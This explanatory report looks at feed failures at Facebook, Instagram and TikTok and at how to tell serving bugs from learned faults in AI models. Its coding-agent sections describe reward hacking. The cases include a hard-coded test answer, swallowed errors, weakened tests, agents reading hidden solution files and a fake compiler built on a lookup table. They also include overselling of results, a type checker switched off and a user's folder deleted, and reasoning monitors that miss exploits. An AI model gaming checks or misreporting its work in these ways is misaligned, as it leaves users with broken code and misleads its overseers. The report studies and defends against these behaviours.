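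The researchers trained eight recommenders on the early months of data and then simulated 24 monthly rounds, retraining after each. A simulated person took an item from a list of 20 recommendations with a probability called the adoption rate, which ranged from 0 to 1. Otherwise the person chose from a set of generally popular items (40%), items from their own history (40%) and unfamiliar items (20%). They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each person's consumption was spread over the items they had consumed, and how unevenly everyone's consumption was spread over the catalogue.

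| Comparison | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| One person's variety after 24 rounds, at higher adoption | Little change or a modest rise | Clear rise with all eight recommenders |
| One person's variety over time, at fixed adoption | Falls | Falls |
| Everyone's variety, at higher adoption | Generally falls | Changes little |
| Overlap between people, from no adoption to full adoption | More than doubles with three recommenders | Rises by about 15% at most |

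With one recommender, SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient for all Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption increased from 0.2 to 0.8, purchases of coffee, the most popular item in the researchers' example, rose by 36%, while purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86.4%.

Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent rise in individual variety comes from comparing people at a single date, because each person's variety falls over time whatever the adoption rate. An operator's A/B test could be misleading in the same way, since the group with more recommendations could look more varied at the end even though both groups had narrowed since the start.

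It is less clear that recommendations cause the fall in variety, because variety also fell when the adoption rate was zero and nobody followed a recommendation. The simulated people made many of their own choices from popular and familiar items, which may be enough to narrow what they chose. The use of the Gini coefficient as the measure may also contribute, since it is 0 for a customer whose first ten purchases are all different, and any repeat purchase raises it.

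The same coefficient can miss narrowing because it leaves out everything a person has never consumed. Someone who buys two products five times each scores 0, while someone who buys nine products once and a tenth eleven times scores 0.45. On Last.fm, SpectralCF lowered the individual coefficient without leading people to new artists, and the researchers attribute this to people shifting their listening among artists they already played. Counting new items in a fixed-length window, such as a person's last 50 plays, would avoid both problems.

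### Facebook's ranking failure, October 2021 to March 2022

An ordinary bug can also make a feed go wrong. Facebook scores posts partly on how likely people are to engage with them, then demotes some that it considers harmful or borderline. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) draws on an internal report to describe how views of harmful content rose when the demotion failed.

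| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The bug enters the system, with no noticeable effect |
| October 2021 | Engineers notice a surge of misinformation in the News Feed but can't find the cause |
| The following months | The surge subsides after a few weeks, then flares up repeatedly |
| March 11, 2022 | Engineers fix the fault |
| March 31, 2022 | The failure becomes public |

Views of posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. According to the same internal report, the failure exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". That figure describes possible exposure, not the share of views that were harmful.

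Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed that it had found inconsistent demotion on five occasions and traced it to a software bug. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics. He also said that very few posts are eligible for demotion, but Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, pointed out that Osborne gave no data. Meta and the internal report can both be right, because a large rise among a small share of posts barely changes the total.

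The public evidence favours a bug. The fault came and went, then ended with a specific repair, which fits a software error better than a constant flaw in the objective. But outsiders have only Meta's statement of the cause and no description of the faulty code.

The ranking objective affected which posts the bug let through. Suppose an ordinary post has an engagement score of 0.10 and a borderline post has a score of 0.16. A demotion that halves the borderline post's score puts it at 0.08, below the ordinary post. If the demotion fails, the borderline post ranks above the ordinary one, although no prediction has changed. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had written in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. Engagement was therefore a known imperfect proxy, and the demotions were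 a workaround for its flaws.

Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* notes that the whistleblower Frances Haugen saw failures like this as a reason for more transparency, or even for giving up ranking by engagement. The bug alone is weak support for giving up engagement ranking, and Facebook's experience with an earlier ranking change is much stronger evidence for it.

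### Meaningful social interactions, 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021) describes the internal point system Facebook used to score these interactions. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, and a substantial comment or reshare 30.

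A feed might rank posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like and 30 for a substantial comment. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a substantial comment would score 0.2 + 0.3, or 0.5 points. A political insult with a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of such a comment would score 0.05 + 1.2, or 1.25, so the feed would rank it higher. The predictions could all be accurate; the fault is in the points that people assigned to each action.

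Facebook's own researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative posts because of the change, and one Polish party's team estimated that its share of negative posts had risen from 50% to 80%. In 2020, Facebook reduced one of the boosts for civic and health content. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this reduction to all content if it would significantly lower the number of interactions, which was the measure in dispute.

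Facebook's researchers had said that its ranking favoured harmful posts. The company publicly answered a broader accusation, saying that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, which began long before social media. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) reports something close to an experiment on the researchers' claim. In September 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero. According to internal documents, people then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

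In this case, the system did what its designers had specified, and changing the objective changed the result without anyone having to find a bug.

### Violent videos on Instagram, February 2025

In late February 2025, Instagram's short-video feed, Reels, showed some users large numbers of videos of killings and accidents. Duffy, in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, dates the reports to Tuesday, February 25, while a CBS News investigation says the videos appeared on Wednesday. Meta apologised on Wednesday night, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Gruber (2025). The company said it had fixed "an error" that made Reels show some users content that "should not have been recommended", but did not explain the error.

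For 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence*, a reporter logged in to the account of a reader whose feed normally showed dogs and bikes, and scrolled for about 15 minutes. He saw a couple of videos of each, but most of the rest were behind "sensitive content" warnings. For this account at least, this rules out the possibility that the complaint was made up from old screenshots.

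Instagram's software had recognised the videos with warning screens as sensitive, so for them the failure probably came after detection, in the step that should have kept them out of recommendations. Some of the violent videos had no warning, so detection may have failed as well.

The Guardian's *Meta apologises over flood of gore, violence and dead bodies on Instagram* (2025) reports that Meta told 404 Media the flood was unrelated to its recent loosening of content rules. Matthew Furman, who runs more than 40 pages of graphic videos, told CBS News that some of his months-old posts suddenly went viral and that he gained about 200,000 followers in a day. He thought that Instagram had changed its algorithm and that his videos spread furthest because they hold people's attention best.

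Furman has no inside knowledge of Instagram's code, but his account is compatible with Meta's. If an error removed a filter, a ranking based on attention would promote such videos, including old ones that the filter had held back.

The normal level of violence in the feed matters too. The Spokesman-Review published *Instagram users are being served gory videos of killing and torture* two years before the flood. CBS News interviewed users who had seen unwanted violence before and after the flood, and identified more than 300 accounts that Instagram recommended even though it had already flagged some of their posts. The sudden rise and quick repair are evidence of an error in February, but they don't explain the violence that remained. A weak filter, a ranking that rewards attention, or both could be responsible for that. An operator who used the week before the flood as a baseline would have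 considered the feed fixed once the extra videos were gone.

### TikTok's generic feed and Instagram's favourite song

A hardware failure can make a feed seem to have lost its personalization. From Sunday, January 25, 2026, TikTok users in the United States saw generic videos, or the same few videos repeatedly, in their normally personalized feeds, according to Engadget's *A TikTok US power outage caused a 'cascading systems failure'* (2026). New uploads showed zero views. TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre, and Oracle, which runs the centre, confirmed a weather-related outage, WYSU (2026) reported.

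The outage came days after TikTok transferred its American business to a new company with plans to retrain the algorithm. Some users suspected censorship, and PBS NewsHour reported that California's governor had announced an investigation into whether TikTok was suppressing criticism of President Trump.

TikTok said the zero views were a display error caused by server timeouts, but its statements did not directly address the strange recommendations. A timeout could cause those too, because the feed may fall back on a general list if it can't load a person's history, and may repeat videos if it can't load the record of what the person has seen. Such a fault would make different people's feeds more alike all at once, whereas the loop in the model by Jiang and colleagues would gradually move each person towards a favourite subject. The evidence therefore points to a software fault set off by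 the outage, but it doesn't rule out a separate change to the ranking.

In October 2026, Instagram kept suggesting one song, "Higher" by the rock band Creed, as the soundtrack for people's posts. Instagram said this was a glitch, according to CNN's *Instagram is sorry it gave users too much Creed* (2026). *Social Media Platform Apologizes to 1990s Rock Band* (Catlin, 2026) reports that the company said it hadn't done this on purpose. If true, that rules out a deliberate promotion but not a feedback loop, which can form without anyone intending it. If people accept a suggested song because it is at the top of the list, the system could count each use as evidence of popularity and keep the song there. A wrong default value would produce the same suggestions without any learning. The public evidence doesn't favour either explanation.

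### Why reports use both "glitch" and "the algorithm"

Within a day of the Creed episode, CNN had called it a glitch, and 星島日報's *Instagram演算法故障，不斷向用戶推薦Creed樂隊熱門歌曲「Higher」* (2026) had called it an algorithm fault, adding that Instagram was still investigating. Reports also differed on what seems to be a single change at X in July 2026. MediaPost's *X* (2026) described the repair of a "coding glitch" that may have filled the main feed with accounts people didn't follow, while Moon (2026), in *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*, described a tweak to the algorithm.

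The same feed failure can be both a "glitch" and a change in "the algorithm." Calling it a glitch means that nobody intended it and someone can fix it. A company can truthfully say this before it knows the cause, and the word also protects it from the suspicion that it chose the result. "The algorithm" means whatever decides what people see. To users, that includes the ranking, filters, stored history and servers, so any visible change is a change in the algorithm. Facebook's failed demotions fit both descriptions, but neither term indicates whether the objective was at fault.

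Outside studies can measure what a feed promotes, but they rarely establish why. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reports that the feed favors posts designed to provoke anger. A ranking that rewards replies could produce that pattern, and so could a broken filter. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that audits done without the platform's cooperation should report only limited, correlational conclusions, because researchers can't assign people to different versions of the feed.

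The same paper warns that a finding can appear or vanish depending on whether the researchers count videos or accounts. It criticises an earlier audit that treated 318 TikTok videos as independent, although videos from one account share its followers and its style. Suppose an audit collects 300 videos, ten from each of 30 accounts, and the correlation between the view counts of videos from the same account is 0.5. The sample then carries only as much information as

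300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

independent videos. An engineer who compares a feed before and after a release faces the same problem, since a few very active accounts can supply most of the items in both samples.

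## Coding agents whose shortcuts surface later as ordinary bugs

A fault in a program can stay hidden for months, until someone uses the part that doesn't work, whereas a feed's faults appear on screen at once. Developers often reward coding models for programs that pass tests. Wang and colleagues point out that such a reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the model reached it. A shortcut can therefore earn the same score as a real solution, and the person who later runs into it sees what looks like an ordinary bug.

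### Three shortcuts in one small program

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent for a function that gets delivery prices from a courier's website. The shop supplies two tests: a 2 kg parcel to France must cost 14.50, and a 5 kg parcel to Spain must cost 22.00. The machine that runs the tests can't reach the courier, so a straightforward program would fail both. The agent should report this problem. Instead, it writes:

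```python
def delivery_charge(weight_kg, country):
    if weight_kg == 2 and country == "France":
        return 14.50
    try:
        return courier_price(weight_kg, country)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

It also changes the second test so that the Spanish price only has to be 0 or more. Both tests now pass, although the program has never received a price from the courier. Once the shop goes live, the courier's website is reachable and most prices are right.

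| Shortcut | What the shop notices | Innocent change that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Error caught and replaced by 0 | A few orders with free delivery whenever the courier's site is down | A programmer prefers a lost delivery charge to a failed checkout |
| Price written in by hand | One French price that stays the same when the courier raises its rates | A placeholder from an early draft |
| Weakened test | Nothing, until a later edit breaks the Spanish prices and the tests still pass | A programmer loosens a test because prices change every month |

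*AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-written code, describes the first pattern as typical. The program absorbs an error and continues in a degraded state that its output doesn't reveal. *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises a similar complaint by Jamie Twiss, who sees assistants moving from obvious crashes to code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix code that used a nonexistent table column. The older versions tended to point out the missing column or add checks. This was one request in a small test, so it illustrates the problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

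### Tests that contradict the task

To measure shortcuts, researchers need tasks where they can recognise one with certainty. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, a single expected answer is wrong, while in the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers for the same input. The agents are told to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if a test is wrong, so any pass is a shortcut.

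In a set of 349 repairs to real open-source projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. In a set of 103 short programming problems, it passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

The agents used four methods. They edited the test, wrote code that checked for the test's exact input, made a function count its calls and give a different answer the second time, or returned an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with. On the conflicting repairs, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the test in more than 79% of their shortcuts, and a list of changed files would reveal those edits. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time.

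Instructions made a large difference on the short problems. On the conflicting version, GPT-5's shortcut rate was 92% with a looser prompt and 1% with the strict one. On the repairs, the strict prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Letting the agent stop and ask for human help worked better there, cutting the rate to 9%.

Results from the looser prompts are also weaker evidence of cheating, because one of those prompts told the agent to pass all the tests. A programmer given the same instruction might reasonably write code to match a wrong test. The strict-prompt results avoid this objection, but they cover only tasks with a contradictory test, so GPT-5's 76% cheating rate can't be applied to its ordinary repairs.

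### Rates depend on the shortcut available

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) put the reference solution and the tests for each of 89 tasks in a folder the agent could find, and logged every access to them. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. A general warning against unintended solutions cut the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol to 15.9%, and an instruction not to open solution or test files cut it to zero. Gemini's rate rose to 59.8% with the general warning and was still 16.3% when the prompt named the forbidden folder.

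The no-warning rates probably overstate deliberate cheating. A note in the folder was meant to discourage exploration, but its printed text only describes the files and doesn't forbid anything. In one run that the benchmark counts as a hack, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. A program copied from a correct solution may also work perfectly, in which case the user would never encounter a bug.

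Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models on two other benchmarks. The models took shortcuts on 78% to 100% of impossible tasks from ImpossibleBench, but on at most 2% of tasks from EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking in code. Of the four, GLM-5.2 took shortcuts most often with the planted files and least often on the impossible tasks. An operator therefore can't look up a single cheating rate for a model.

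Three more benchmarks cover different kinds of tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools, and *SWE-Marathon* (2026) consists of software projects that take hours.

| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| *BAITBENCH* | From 20.8% of solutions for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | From 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
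| *SWE-Marathon* | At least one attempted exploit on 15 of 20 tasks, but none that earned a reward |

On *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking on one set of mathematics problems, but models behaved differently from one another where a task did allow it. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 mostly hacked by writing training examples from the test questions they had failed. GPT models rarely hacked, and when they did, they usually repeated an experiment with different random seeds and kept the best score, as careless human researchers also do.

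Shortcuts can make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, but published no percentage. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card for GPT-5.6.

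Asking models to work honestly has had mixed results. It lowered the hacking rate on *BAITBENCH* by only 6.2 percentage points. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces results from an earlier METR test, from June 2025, in which a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt, 70% when asked not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only intended methods. These percentages are all multiples of five, so each probably comes from about 20 runs. If so, chance could explain the differences.

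### When a program passes only the visible tests

None of these benchmarks directly measures how often a user gets a broken program. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, come closer. They set 30 large programming tasks, gave the agents tests of individual features, and held back other tests that combined those features. Their measure is

gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests.

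One of the largest gaps between visible and held-out test scores came from a fake compiler written by Codex. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The fake compiler then looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software that managed the attempts selected the fake because it had the higher visible score.

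Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built parts that worked individually but not when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns produced by its code for joining tables.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) requires more evidence than failed hidden tests and looks in the code for values copied from the visible tests or hard-coded answers. The stricter approach seems better for finding a cause, because weaker models had larger gaps despite doing about as well on the visible tests, and a lack of skill could explain that. Whatever its cause, the gap helps users decide whether to trust the program. Among the worst tenth of results, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every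 tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

Showing the agent more tests doesn't reliably narrow the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

### Evidence from everyday use

The best figures from normal work are much lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, covers 8,600 coding-agent sessions from the group's own staff and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions. An AI judge found severe overselling, such as reporting success after a failed test, in 1.8% of sessions, and severe weakening of tests or reviews in 1.9%. Almost half of the weakening cases came from one user, whose sessions had unusually detailed review rules.

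In one session, the agent switched off the type checker for files in two directories by adding a line to each file, instead of fixing the type errors. A user of such a program could later run into a crash that the checker would have prevented.

These rates aren't comparable to the benchmark results. They count only severe cases, many sessions had no test or review that an agent could weaken, and some cases involved skipped reviews of code that may have been fine. The sessions also end before most bugs would appear. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports frequent overselling, but the agents were used on unusually difficult tasks that are hard to check. Nobody seems to have followed agent-written code long enough to measure how many later bugs began as shortcuts.

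### Checks for a user or reviewer

**Developers can run tests that the agent has not seen.** The shop could hide a test for the price of a 3 kg parcel to Italy and run it on a machine that can reach the courier. Tests that combine several features are likely to find more shortcuts. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests cut shortcuts to almost zero but also made agents worse at legitimate tasks. Read-only tests are a compromise because the agent can't edit them but can still tailor its code to a particular test.

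Changing the inputs can expose these shortcuts. A 2.1 kg parcel to France would bypass the handwritten price. Adding a comment to a test program would make the fake compiler's table lookup fail, although a comment doesn't change what a program does. Searching the code for numbers that appear in the tests, such as 14.50, also helps.

A reviewer can look for **swallowed errors** by searching for code that catches every kind of error and checking what it does next. *AIRA* also lists over-optimistic return values and tests that cover only normal use. The most direct check is to disconnect the courier's website and run the function. It should report a failure. If it returns a price of 0 instead, the code is swallowing the error.

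**Reviewers can compare the agent's claims with the results.** Transluce's judge lists each claim and looks for the matching action and output. The claim "All tests pass" requires a test run after the last edit, so a reviewer who can't find one should rerun the tests on a fresh copy. In one session, a faulty tool returned sixteen blank answers to questions meant for the user, and the agent recorded a specific decision for each. Signs that an agent got stuck, such as swearing, are a reason to check more carefully. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports a success rate of 12% for runs with swearing, against 39% overall, though 88 of the 102 models never swore.

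**Reviewers should check every edit to a test.** They should rerun the original tests on the new code and confirm that any changed test still fails when the program is wrong. Adding a missing field to a test's sample data is a repair, but deleting the comparison that failed only removes the check. For example, the weakened Spanish test would still pass if the shop deliberately made every price 1.

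Breaking something on purpose also exposes accidental faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a live agent system in which 67 checks passed for months because the software looked for their code in the wrong field and ran nothing. Its engineers found out when they deliberately broke what a new check was testing and the check still passed.

AI reviewers can help find these shortcuts, but they miss many. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, they caught 86% to 89% of shortcuts in short problems and 42% to 65% in larger repairs. One reviewer accepted an agent's explanation that it had kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop using that setting.

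### The files that Codex deleted

In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted their files while working in Codex. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux investigated a handful of reports, and Willison (2026) quotes his explanation. Most cases occurred when Codex had full access to the computer, without a sandbox (a restricted area for running programs) or automatic review. The model tried to change HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It deleted the personal folder instead, which Sottiaux called an "honest mistake".

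The model may have changed the HOME variable for a single command and then used it again to clean up. By then, HOME would have pointed back to the personal folder.

The shop's handwritten price and weakened test turn two failures into passes. Deleting a user's personal folder, however, would more likely ruin the task than raise the score, which favours Sottiaux's explanation, even though METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on tests.

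Training could still have contributed. If an agent is trained on disposable copies of a computer, careless deletion may not lower its reward, so training would not discourage the habit. That would be a learned fault, but it would be reward hacking only if the deletions had also raised the agent's reward.

Investigators might be able to tell from the session logs whether the model meant to delete the temporary folder and whether it told the user afterwards. Transluce's rules for judging severity similarly distinguish a mistaken belief that had some basis from a fabricated result that had none. An honest report would be evidence of a mistake, although an agent can also report a shortcut openly, as Claude Opus 5 did.

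A stronger test would repeat the same tasks in a sandbox and change only the condition for passing. If deletions became more common when passing required an empty folder, that would point to a shortcut. If they depended only on how the model handled HOME, a mistake would be more likely. OpenAI could also check its training records, as it did for the goblins, to see whether runs with risky deletions scored higher than other runs on the same task. Sottiaux's statement describes the conditions for the deletions but gives no results from either comparison, so "honest mistake" is a reasonable reading of the sequence of events, but it leaves open what role training played.

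## Finding out whether the cause is the software or the training

A company that runs its own model can change one part of the system at a time and see whether a fault goes away. It should save the evidence first, because a restart or a slow experiment may leave nothing to examine. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, classified serious incidents at Microsoft and found that 19.7% cleared up by themselves.

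The tests below run from quick checks of records to a comparison that needs the training team's help.

| Test, in order | Result that points to software | Result that fits a learned fault | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the raw output | Good tokens, bad display | Bad tokens | The product may have sent the model a damaged input |
| Compare the start time with every recent change | Fault began with a server or app change | Fault began with a new checkpoint | Old bugs can surface late; changes overlap |
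| Call the model without the product | Fault disappears | Fault remains | Standing instructions can trigger a learned habit |
| Run the same weights on a reference implementation | Fault disappears | Fault remains | Some bugs appear only under load |
| Run the previous checkpoint on the current servers | Old checkpoint fails too | Old checkpoint works | Software can mishandle only the new model |
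| Look for clusters | Bad replies share a chip or server group | Bad replies share a topic, language or setting | Routers send certain prompts to certain servers |
| Score good and bad outputs with the training reward | Bad outputs score lower | Bad outputs score the same or higher | The reward may be blind to the fault |

### Saving the output and dating the fault

The record of a bad reply should include the tokens, the complete input with any text the product added, the reason the reply ended, the checkpoint, the sampling settings and the server. Saving only the text is risky, because the step that converts tokens to text can fail too. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines 929 bugs in five programs that run language models. Because of one bug, Llama.cpp showed Unicode characters correctly on the command line but not in server mode.

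If the saved tokens decode to a good answer, the fault is in the conversion or the display, and the engineer can skip the remaining tests.

The start time is when the first bad reply appears in the logs, which may be weeks before the first complaint. Investigators have to compare it with a long list of changes, and few companies record them all. Murphy and Underwood argue in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps* that a model's version should cover its training data, later training steps, filters, standing instructions and even changes to its architecture that should make no difference.

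At a company that changes its systems constantly, a fault appearing soon after a change is weak evidence that the change caused it. If a company makes 24 changes a day at random times, there is a 63% chance that at least one falls in the hour before any given fault. The real cause may also be much older. Facebook's ranking bug was in the system for about two years before it had a visible effect.

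Engineers may also find no matching change and conclude that users are behaving differently. *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring* (2022), a set of Stanford course notes, warns that many apparent shifts in users' data come from internal errors. Examples include missing values that software filled in wrongly, the wrong model version, and a bug in the app that forces people to use it differently.

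### Removing the product

The engineer next sends the saved input straight to the model. If the reply is now good, a later component, such as a safety filter, probably spoiled the original reply. Chen and colleagues attributed 3.8% of Microsoft's incidents to malfunctioning filters, some of which blocked valid prompts or replies. If the reply is still bad, the engineer can remove the standing instructions, memory and tools one at a time.

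A fault that disappears when the standing instructions are removed may still come from the weights. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was strongest under the instructions for its Nerdy personality, but OpenAI traced it to training. Running the same instructions on an older checkpoint can help identify the cause. If the fault doesn't appear there, the newer weights have changed how the model responds to those instructions.

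### Running the same weights on trusted software

A reference implementation is a slow, trusted way of running the same weights. If the fault disappears there, the fast software or its hardware is probably responsible. Liu and colleagues describe a model that gave different output in the serving program vLLM than in its original implementation, because vLLM had an error in a calculation that depends on each word's position.

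This test is necessary because serving bugs can produce almost every kind of degenerate text. Liu and colleagues found 102 bugs that produced unexpected tokens. The text was garbled in 37 cases, meaningless in 20, too short or never-ending in 15, and repetitive in 13. In the remaining 17, it changed with the software or hardware even after users had switched off all randomness.

Two programs running the same model can produce different results even when both work correctly. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares the software that trains a model with the software that serves it, using the same weights and text. The programs computed different token probabilities, and at some positions the most likely token also differed. After one such difference, the rest of the two replies can be completely different.

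According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the training and inference programs use different low-level routines, add numbers in different orders and round to different precision. The mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different ones.

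The engineer should compare how often the fault occurs and ignore small differences in wording. Suppose 3% of replies loop on the live servers and none of 400 replies to the same prompts loop on the reference implementation. If the true rate were 3% on both, the chance of seeing no loops in 400 replies would be about 1 in 200,000. With only 50 replies, the chance would be 22%, so seeing no loops would be weak evidence that the rates differ.

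The reference implementation can also score a saved reply without writing a new one. The engineer feeds it the original input and the saved tokens, and at each position compares the two probabilities of the token that the server chose:

δ = log p_server(token) − log p_reference(token).

Healthy replies show how large δ normally gets. If the server gave a Thai token a probability of 0.30 and the reference gives it 0.00001, δ is 10.3, far more than rounding should cause.

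| Probability on the server | Probability on the reference | Likely place of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very low | Arithmetic on the server |
| Very low | Very low | Code that selects the token |
| High | High | Weights, or a damaged input |

The Codex bug that switched languages affected token selection, so it probably belongs in the middle row. A single unlikely token is weak evidence of a bug, because a token with probability 0.00001 should come up about once in 100,000 draws. The evidence is much stronger if the sampling settings should have excluded that token.

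A lightly loaded test machine may never reproduce a fault that depends on heavy traffic. Liu and colleagues attribute 39 bugs to errors in how programs handle simultaneous work. In one of them, workers interfered with each other because they shared a variable in the code that picks tokens. One of Anthropic's serving faults depended on how many requests the chip processed together. The engineer should also replay the saved requests at the load the servers had when the fault occurred.

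The opposite error is possible if both programs load the same damaged file. Companies often convert a model's weights to another format before serving it. Liu and colleagues found eight bugs that produced wrong model files without warning. The reference implementation should therefore load the original checkpoint from training.

### Running the old weights on the new servers

If the previous checkpoint shows the same fault on the current servers, the new weights are unlikely to be the cause. If the previous checkpoint works correctly, the new weights may be the cause, but the engineer should also run them on the old server software. The invented rates below show why.

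| Cause | Old weights, old software | Old weights, new software | New weights, old software | New weights, new software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving fault | 0.1% | 4% | 0.1% | 4% |
| Learned fault | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 4% |
| New software mishandles the new model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% |

An engineer who tests only the old weights on the new software will see 0.1% in both of the last two rows and may blame training for a software bug. Liu and colleagues trace 65 bugs to software that did not properly support a particular model. Another 17 came from mismatched precision. In one, a model converted to 8-bit numbers produced wrong tokens because it ran on software set up for a 16-bit format.

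An older checkpoint can also have the same learned fault, which makes the servers appear to be the cause. For example, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was already too flattering. Where storage allows, it is worth testing several earlier checkpoints, including one from well before the first complaint.

### Looking for clusters

Bad replies that share a chip, region or server group suggest a serving fault. For example, Chen and colleagues mention faulty graphics chips that processed requests incorrectly and produced gibberish. If the bad replies instead share a topic, language or personality setting, that suggests a problem with the model's weights or the product.

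A cluster of failures around one endpoint is less informative, because an endpoint usually combines one model with its own servers. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) found that about 96% of 156 serious incidents at Microsoft affected only one endpoint.

Routing can also make a learned fault look like a hardware fault. Murphy and Underwood describe providers that split their servers into pools by model and by maximum input length. Suppose all long documents go to one pool, and the model has learned to repeat itself on them. The repetitive replies will all come from that pool, even though its hardware is fine. To tell whether the model or the hardware is at fault, the engineer can send some long documents to other servers and some short questions to the suspect pool.

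### Scoring the outputs with the training reward

In the last test, the engineer takes pairs of good and bad outputs for the same prompts and scores them with the exact reward used in training. OpenAI's goblin audit used this kind of test. If the bad outputs score higher, training could have reinforced them, and the engineer can then check whether the fault became more common during the training run.

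The size of the reward advantage also matters. With the KL penalty at β = 0.1, an advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the bad output by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the fault has become 50 times as common, that advantage alone probably doesn't explain it. The engineer could then look for another reward with the same bias, or for training examples that an earlier model wrote. This is a rough guide, because real training rarely matches the formula exactly.

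A model's written reasoning may not reveal reward hacking. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained models on faulty rewards, and an AI monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited those rewards.

### The most telling contrast

A serving fault should usually lower the score that training optimised, because training has already pushed the weights towards high-scoring outputs and accidental damage will mostly make the outputs score worse. A reward-caused fault remains after training because the reward did not penalise it, so the score should stay steady or rise.

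This is an inference from how training works rather than a result from a study comparing the scores of many diagnosed faults. The goblin audit and the A/B tests in which users preferred the flattering GPT-4o give good support to the part about reward. The experiments with image generators and coding agents also produced outputs that scored well but were plainly bad, such as Codex's fake compiler.

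The evidence on the serving side is weaker. Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect its 2025 serving faults, but this may not contradict the inference, because a benchmark is different from the training reward and most requests were unaffected. The engineer should compare affected replies with normal replies to the same prompts, so that healthy traffic doesn't hide the difference.

Several kinds of fault break the pattern even then.

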